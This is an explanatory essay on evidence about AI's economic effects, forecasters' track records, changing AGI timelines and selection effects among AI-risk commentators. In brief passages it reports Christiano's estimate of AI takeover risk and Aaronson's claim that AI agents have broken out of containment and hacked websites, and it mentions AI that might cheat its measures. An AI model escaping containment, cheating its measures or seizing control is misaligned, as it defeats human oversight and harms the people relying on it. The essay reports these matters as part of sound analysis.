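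National statistics can't yet show whether AI has raised productivity, because productivity growth often varies by more than half a percentage point from year to year for unrelated reasons. GDP is a particularly poor guide at the moment because building a data centre counts towards it whether or not the chips do anything useful. An investment boom can therefore raise GDP growth before AI has made anyone more productive.

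### What happened when programmers adopted AI

AI has gone further in programming than in any other occupation, so programming best shows what happens after adoption. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

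The company took ten months to go from 21 pull requests a month per active developer to 44. The typical change also became larger, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces or working more days. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Some stricter statistical methods gave much smaller estimates of the effect of adopting AI, including one indistinguishable from zero.

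The details resemble the history of electric motors. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but the gain in older ones was small and might have been chance. Similarly, new factories gained more from electricity than old ones with overhead shafts. AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases. That fits the incremental view's claim that better models aren't enough by themselves, but the comparison is weak because so few developers were working without AI by then.

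Review became the bottleneck as the company's total pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure would not show problems that build up slowly. He and colleagues think the company's results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because it had unlimited AI budgets and strong pressure to use them.

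Pull requests are still only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and measured AI's effect at each stage between writing code and releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, output changed as follows:

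| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180 percent rise in commits therefore led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the economy, and it means that human effort limits output here too.

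The effect shrinks again when software reaches users. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where some of the largest benefits may be.

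Incrementalists see this as confirming the weak-link argument in the industry where AI should face the fewest obstacles. Even when code is easy to produce, people still have to decide what is worth building, and users have no more hours in the day for apps. Anthropic has run into the same limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that its staff were producing more code and closing more sales per person, but that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

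Someone who expects fast change would emphasize that the gains are growing, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent and later tools brought the total increase to 30 percent. They would also expect human review to be a bottleneck only until AI can do it, and the company in He and colleagues' study handed much of its review to AI within months. Demirer and colleagues agree that the gap could narrow if AI wrote code that needed less checking or took over later stages. AI companies can also automate their own research without releasing any apps.

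The incremental view better describes the AI tools people used up to spring 2026. Whether that remains true depends a good deal on how well the code that no person reviewed works over time.

### Jobs

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased and 95.7 percent saw no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier. Most of the firms surveyed didn't use AI. But even if every firm that reported a change was using AI, about three-quarters of the firms using it saw no change.

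Totals could hide losses among particular workers, and the main studies of such losses, which Karger and colleagues summarise, conflict. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Wages in these occupations rose, which suggests that firms were relying on fewer but more experienced people.

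Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Danish data, but it wasn't related to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, the losses should be larger at firms that used it. Something else may have reduced junior hiring, such as higher interest rates or the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring spree.

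The Danish result seriously undercuts the simplest version of the American story, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still put off hiring junior programmers because its managers expect to need fewer of them soon. It may also lose orders to a rival that uses AI.

Other evidence is mixed too. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the US had remained broadly stable. A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022. One would expect wages in those sectors to have fallen if demand for the work had collapsed, but they hadn't.

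Interviews give some support to the idea that hiring changes first. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, as David would have predicted. Junior technical positions have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. Companies that agree to talk to their AI supplier are hardly typical, but reduced hiring would explain how young people could lose out while almost every firm reports no change. It would also fit either view, since earlier technologies that spread over decades eliminated particular jobs too.

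### Why the figures fit both views

The incremental and fast-change views both describe the present well, since the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams made much the same forecast for early 2029. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the view of AI as normal technology is correct unless some future discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. The two sides mostly disagree about what would follow such a discontinuity, which hasn't happened.

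The time-savings series offers one possible test. If savings keep growing by a third each year, they will reach about 7 percent of working hours in early 2030 and add a little under two percentage points to productivity growth that year. That would be a boom by recent standards, but far from growth of 20 percent. For the fast-change view to be right, savings would therefore have to start growing much faster at some point. If AI can finish year-long tasks by 2030, as METR's trend implies, and workers' savings are still growing by only a third a year, that will be strong evidence for the incremental view. Savings that double every few months would be strong evidence against it. But the survey could miss the change, because a company with thousands of agents and a dozen employees would barely affect its results.

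## Which forecasts held up and who changed their minds

AI's abilities have grown faster than almost anyone forecast, and the incremental view may be rare among AI-risk commentators because this progress changed the minds of people who once held it. But AI's effects on jobs and economic growth have stayed about as small as both sides expected, and the best-known commentators who changed their minds in 2026 had not held the incremental view before.

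### Forecasts of AI's abilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, in what it called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the institute first scored the forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those concerned AI's performance on tests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

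| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four questions, though the experts also thought each outcome was less than 50% likely.

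Some of the AI experts' lead over the superforecasters may come from a general optimism about technology in one's own field, which happened to suit AI in these years. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture, but this brought their forecasts closer to the outcome only in AI. The median expert forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

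Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. The tournament is therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI, but it gives little reason to adopt the long-run views of the most accurate forecasters.

Argument alone rarely changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists began more worried about AI than the superforecasters. The participants then debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much.

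Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known individual forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay on how AI might develop up to that year. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) went through the predictions with him and called them "frighteningly accurate". Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, also thinks the scenario held up surprisingly well.

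These judgements are harder to interpret than the tournament's scores because they assess a story as a whole, and Asterisk made its assessment in conversation with Kokotajlo, who wrote it. Selection is also a problem, because people have little reason to reread scenarios from 2021 that proved wrong. But Kokotajlo did publish detailed predictions with dates, which few of his critics had done.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

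The broadest recent comparison is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI's progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic.

Todd was too cautious as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for such an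 achievement.

He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 percent might later raise it from 10 to 20 percent, but he tended to expect a rise from 10 to about 12.

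Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports his position, as do most of the errors he admits. He also chose which forecasts to compare. However, anyone can check the test scores, and the results of the 2022 tournament also suggest that forecasters were too cautious.

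His verdict on company leaders is more generous. According to Todd, someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done quite well, but 18 months is three times six. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. The unsigned website had settled only five predictions by September and marked four as wrong. Three of those came from AI executives:

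- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its hit rate is weak evidence about executives' forecasts in general. It is also stricter than Todd about timing, counting a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss rather than a modest error. Todd's standard is more useful for judging whether to expect upheaval in three years or in thirty, while the site's is better for judging whether to believe an executive about next year.

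### Forecasts of jobs and growth

Fast-change writers mostly did not predict that AI would transform the economy by 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI took some jobs by late 2026 and caused turmoil among junior programmers, while the rest of the labour market kept going. In reality, nearly all firms report that AI has not changed their employment, and researchers disagree about whether it has cost young programmers their jobs.

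Some executives went further. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, but the five years don't end until 2030. Altman's prediction about agents is harder to judge, because companies now give agents real work, but they started later and do so less widely than he suggested.

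Revenue is the one economic measure on which the cautious forecasts clearly failed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

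Customers are paying for AI sooner than expected, which is evidence against the view that AI would find few uses. Yet $100 billion in revenue is only about a tenth of one percent of world output, so revenue can far exceed forecasts without noticeably affecting economic growth. Revenue growth may also have begun to slow. Todd's forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and in November Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed.

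Incrementalists and Todd can both say that the economy has behaved as they predicted, so that forecast can't count against either side. Hardly anything so far has tested what they disagree about. Most of the surprises concerned capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said that rapid progress in capability was compatible with their view.

Those surprises do weaken the belief, often held alongside the incremental view, that AGI is decades away. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the Olympiad three years before it did, so their late dates for AGI deserve less trust. They also gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 percent.

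The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar complaint about sceptics in general. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have named certain signs that it was time to panic, including AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving the Millennium Prize problems. He says these things have now happened and the sceptics have moved on to new signs. This is a fair criticism of people who once named such signs and now dismiss them. But the list included nothing about jobs or growth, so the criticism doesn't apply to economists who had always been waiting for changes in those.

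### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later and then earlier again, as did many people in the field. OpenAI's first reasoning models made very early dates for AGI popular at the start of 2025. By the second half of the year, according to Wiblin (2026), people expected AI to disrupt the world even later than they had before those models appeared.

The *AI 2027* team also pushed back its forecast, but by less than newspapers reported. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the team already thought an AI better than any human programmer would arrive about a year and a half later than in the story, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The story followed the mode, the single most likely date, while forecasters usually quote the median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened.

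The mode and median of a forecast can differ by years because AI could take far longer than expected but can't arrive before today. In August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an automated programmer a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by January 2030, and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, which the team published in January 2026, criticizes journalists for comparing the team's old mode with its new median. Some had also mistaken Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's.

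*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August forecasts for when AI will become an automated programmer. An AI meets that definition if the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They thought AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

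Less than three months later, the team returned to 2027. Every forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects a superhuman AI researcher that year unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all office work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

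The team's calculation runs as follows:

1. On METR's figures, Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 times the old one without AI, instead of twice, so AI is multiplying it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.
2. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the team's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a multiple that high by November.
3. The team kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

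There are two weak points. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and the same arithmetic would then give AI a far less startling multiple of about 1.2. The team also relies on a model that has just failed badly. The team calls its analysis highly preliminary and couldn't establish why the model was wrong, so the fault may lie in the part that produces the new date. Simpler extrapolations without the model give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, which is some reassurance, though several of them depend on AI companies' reports about themselves.

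Mowshowitz, who has long expected rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks most of these revisions were months overdue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving. But he worries that some people are now overreacting. The team revised only its dates. Since at least April 2025, it had expected automated AI research to transform the world.

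### Christiano

Paul Christiano was for years the best-known defender of gradual takeoff among AI-risk researchers. He changed his mind about timing, and had said in advance what would lead him to do so. The change might seem to support the idea that events won people over.

In early 2022 Christiano recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and of a "hard" takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He conceded in 2025. The test was narrow, since he admitted his forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in, but very few commentators have published in advance how a result would change their views.

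By November 2026 Christiano had moved much further. In three lectures in Toronto, he warned of a high risk that AI systems would take control of the world within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

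Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's reasons were recent ones. He cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people shared that view.

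The new forecast is hard to reconcile with Christiano's old definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Output is growing by about 3 percent a year, so no such four-year doubling has begun. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. It could still be slow if the physical economy took several years to respond.

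Christiano's view of AI's impact seems to have changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. While arguing with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano already expected AI's transformation of the economy to take only a few years once it began. He therefore held the fast-change view both before and after he changed his mind.

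### Patel

Dwarkesh Patel comes closer to having changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that early in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years off, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

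Patel had watched AI go from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord point out that AI is much better at proving theorems than at asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. He argues that mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mostly want methods that work and can find many of them by patiently trying ideas and combining results from different areas. He adds that Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

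One reader objected that somebody first has to decide what counts as progress and turn it into a measure that AI can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. His answer works better for text prediction than for research as a whole, because a company also has to choose which measures to devote its computing power to.

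Patel forecasts that once AI is good at AI research, a single year will bring as much progress as the whole distance from GPT-3 to GPT-6. He changed his mind about how soon AI could learn to do other jobs, and by what route, but events in the wider economy had little to do with it. He is no more impressed than before by what AI does for most workers. He still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't work as his video editor.

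### Erdil and others who stayed sceptical

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, had seen the same evidence when he debated Kokotajlo on 27 November. He told Patel that it had not made him confident that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and data. He gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even Erdil's figure is high enough that governments need a serious plan.

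Over a longer period, however, Erdil has moved a long way:

| | Earlier forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | In 2023: AI able to do almost any remote job by about 2027 | Fully automated AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | In 2023: the same ability by about 2063. In 2025: about 2045 | Full automation by about 2040 |
| Christiano | In 2022: a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |
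| Patel | Early in 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | Superintelligence by 2030 |

Erdil's median has moved about 20 years earlier since 2023, mostly before METR's report, while Kokotajlo's date has hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ. Erdil is also unusual in having given most weight to economic evidence, namely the growth of AI companies' revenue. Even so, he was not an incrementalist at any point in the table's last two years, because he expected explosive growth to follow full automation.

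Most people who took the incremental view, or something close to it, have kept it. Narayanan still defended it in July 2026. Williams counts him among the "responsible" sceptics, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker. One reason Williams gives for their doubts is that predictions of the largest and fastest change in history need very strong evidence, but he concedes that none of their arguments is decisive.

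Some people outside the field have started to take the AI forecasters more seriously. One is the journalist Dylan Matthews, who knew effective altruism mainly for its work on global health when he went to his first conference on it in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now urges readers to keep an open mind. He also works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the research on AI risk, so it is hard to tell how much events changed his mind and how much the people around him did.

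Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their debate with predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

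## Who becomes an AI-risk commentator

Someone who expects AI to radically change the world within a few years has a much stronger reason to write about its dangers, or to change careers because of them, than someone who expects the effects to build up over decades. The second person can keep studying malaria or monetary policy. The fast-change view could therefore be common among AI-risk commentators even if most equally well-informed people rejected it. Statisticians call this a selection effect because the pattern comes from who joins the group.

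Suppose 1,000 people know enough about AI to comment on it, and 200 of them hold the fast-change view. If 10 percent of those 200 become AI-risk commentators, and 1 percent of the other 800 do, there will be 20 commentators who expect fast change and eight who don't. About 71 percent of commentators would then hold a view that only 20 percent of informed people share, even if nobody reasoned badly.

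In this example, the odds that an informed person expects fast change are 1 to 4. People who expect it become commentators at ten times the rate of the rest, which multiplies the odds by ten, so among commentators they are 10 to 4. The table gives the share of commentators who would expect fast change under other assumptions.

| Share of informed people who expect fast change | Believers join at 2 times the others' rate | 10 times | 50 times |
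|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 98% |

Someone who knew only that about 70 percent of commentators expect fast change couldn't tell whether a fifth or a twentieth of informed people do too. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often people with each view become commentators. The evidence consists of personal testimony, a few small surveys, and some facts about money and hiring.

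### Why a consistent incrementalist might stay away

Robin Hanson, a relative sceptic who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, took part in the AI-risk conversation when it was just starting. It has since grown much larger, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he says it seems years since anyone in it engaged with him on the subject. He thinks his views may be closer to those of people who considered the topic and then "found better things to do". He also says in passing, without giving figures, that advocates have far more resources than sceptics.

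Hanson's forecast helps explain why people who agree with him would be scarce among AI-risk commentators. He expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar quality, and he expects the systems' abilities to grow no faster than customers can put them to use. People would then deal with most problems as they appear. Losing control of an AI that runs a company or an army would resemble a coup by human managers or generals, a danger societies already have ways of limiting. Hanson would rather invest money now and spend the larger sum on safety later, when engineers can see how AI does the tasks where loss of control would matter.

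That is an argument for not working on AI risk yet. If incrementalists follow it, most people who work on AI risk will be people who reject it.

Hanson's account is more reliable on whether he has been ignored than on why. He admits he has read only a small fraction of what others have written on the subject since the early days, and those writers may think they have already answered him.

### Which arguments get made

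Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, is uneasy that selection affects the arguments about AI risk as well as the people who make them. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent much time producing arguments for worry, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. He was responding to very high estimates of the risk, such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070, when his own was about 10 percent.

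Sempere quotes a colleague who compares this to Christian apologetics. More people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so the published arguments look lopsided whether or not Christianity is true. Likewise, people whose first reaction is that AI risk is nonsense will rarely spend years in the field as dissidents, so the best sceptical case may never get written. The same colleague points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, once had similar resources to use against creationists.

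Sempere also cites Philip Trammell, who has described how selection can work in stages. If 100 people hear a five-step argument, each step persuades 80 percent of those who reach it, and anyone who isn't persuaded leaves, then only 33 people accept the whole argument. But they make up 80 percent of the 41 who stayed to hear the last step, who are the people who know the argument best. The believers also notice that each sceptic wasn't persuaded by a step that most listeners accepted, so they will feel very secure in their belief whether or not the argument is right.

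The case for fast change is a theoretical argument with several steps, from automated research to superintelligence to a transformed economy. In one comparison of forecasters, those who were worried about AI gave more weight to such arguments than those who weren't. People who distrust these arguments presumably leave the field early.

One reader who shares the worry about AI told Sempere that this argument was not very strong, because people have by now put a lot of work into both sides, and having ten times as many people on one side matters much less for finding the thousandth argument than the tenth. The reader also thought that outsiders face more social pressure to dismiss the idea of an AI takeover than insiders face to accept it. Another commenter objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, existed to promote concern about AI, while no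 equivalent organisation made the case against. Narayanan and Kapoor have since partly filled that gap on the speed of change.

The 2022 forecasting tournament comes closest to testing whether hearing all the arguments is enough to change people's minds. Its superforecasters had not made careers out of AI risk, and four months of debate hardly changed their views. This suggests that the commentators don't hold their views simply because they know more of the arguments. But the superforecasters had a poor record of predicting AI's progress, so their resistance wasn't a sign of better judgement about the technology.

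### Publishing, hiring and money

Much AI safety research appears outside journals. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field built its own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work. Most academics dismissed the field until quite recently, and one Harvard researcher compares their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion."

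Speed was another reason to use the field's forums. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay that matters much more to someone who expects AGI within two years than to someone who expects it in 2060. The forums therefore suit people who expect AGI soon. An economist who expects slow change can publish in an economics journal, where fewer people who follow AI risk will see the work.

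Personal networks probably help preserve the existing mix of opinion. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, and working in AI alignment isn't enough. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger. Although he wasn't testing anyone's opinions, people who hire their acquaintances will tend to hire people who think as they do. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants, the preferences of the people choosing among them could matter more than before.

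*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. One of them, Richard Ngo, complained that the field favours people who are concerned about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants. Eight of the 17 thought the field too insular. The interviewer looked for varied opinions but approached only people who took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so this group was also selected for concern about AI risk. Of the five who said whether AI progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, four thought it likely and one thought it unlikely. Five is a tiny sample, but this is one of the few direct counts of how fast people in the field expect AI to progress.

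The money comes from a narrow range of donors. American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on people who worry about transformative AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder, according to a disclosure in the article.

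Hanson therefore seems right about philanthropic money. But the total doesn't show how much went to people who expect slow change, and the same foundation paid for Karger and colleagues' survey, which is some of the best evidence incrementalists have. Economists also don't need a grant to be sceptical, because universities already pay them. AI companies have far more money than any foundation, and they gain from the belief that AI will soon be extremely capable. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

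*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how these activities reinforce one another. In its opening example, a hypothetical computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job at an AI company. By then the same community is shaping what journalists and policymakers think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people follow much the same path. Career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions all help keep the community together. The study explains how a set of beliefs can spread and last, whether or not those beliefs are true.

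### Deference to a few forecasters

The number of commentators who hold a view also overstates the evidence for it if many of them defer to the same few people. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and a related forum answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most often named were Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

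None of these five held the incremental view. They were also not fully independent sources. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a single cluster because their forecasts rested on similar assumptions or arguments. If a hundred people all took their dates from Cotra's report, their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond the report itself.

Still, many respondents said they relied mainly on their own judgement, which counts against the idea that everyone is copying. They may have overstated their independence, because people on these forums take pride in thinking for themselves. Ole Jorgensen, another of the 17 interviewees, suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring." The survey was open to anyone and predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about when advanced AI would arrive, not how fast the economy would then change.

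### People who leave

The gap could widen further as commentators leave the field. If those in the first example who expect fast change were twice as likely as the others to still be writing five years later, their share would rise from 71 to 83 percent. Nobody seems to have tracked who leaves or why, and the anecdotes are hard to interpret.

Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. One commenter, almost certainly reacting to this, wrote that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. The commenter valued a range of views among staff, but thought that colleagues less worried about AI had damaged trust by using what they learned to speed up its development. An employer who took this advice might well end up with fewer sceptics. Erdil and Besiroglu are a poor example of incrementalists lost in this way, though, because they expected explosive growth.

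A co-founder who left the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on how to think better, later wrote that the organisation had a partly hidden aim of making participants scared about AI risk and possibly recruiting them. A person who had attended two of the workshops found neither dishonest, but had heard conflicting stories about the organisation and thought the co-founder's account could realistically be true. Sempere, who had been involved in a related camp for young people, noticed that people's estimates of AI risk tend to rise when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he attributed this to social pressure. Another possible explanation is that people learn more about AI when they live near the companies building it, and nobody has the data to separate the two.

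### What selection can't show

Selection in who becomes a commentator is a reason to distrust a count of commentators' views, but it doesn't make the fast-change view false or weaken the arguments about computing power and automated research.

Early entrants may also have joined because they judged the evidence well. They took advanced AI seriously in 2015, when doing so did little for an academic's reputation, and events have since supported their views on AI's abilities. Williams cites this record as a reason for sceptics like himself to take them seriously. The record is less useful on the main disagreement, which is about the pace of AI's impact, because someone who predicts AI's abilities well may have no special insight into how quickly hospitals or ministries change.

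*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Learning these concepts may make people worry, or perhaps only people who already worry learn them. Because the experts were surveyed only once, the results don't show whether the concern or the knowledge came first.

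### Do economists learn to misjudge AI?

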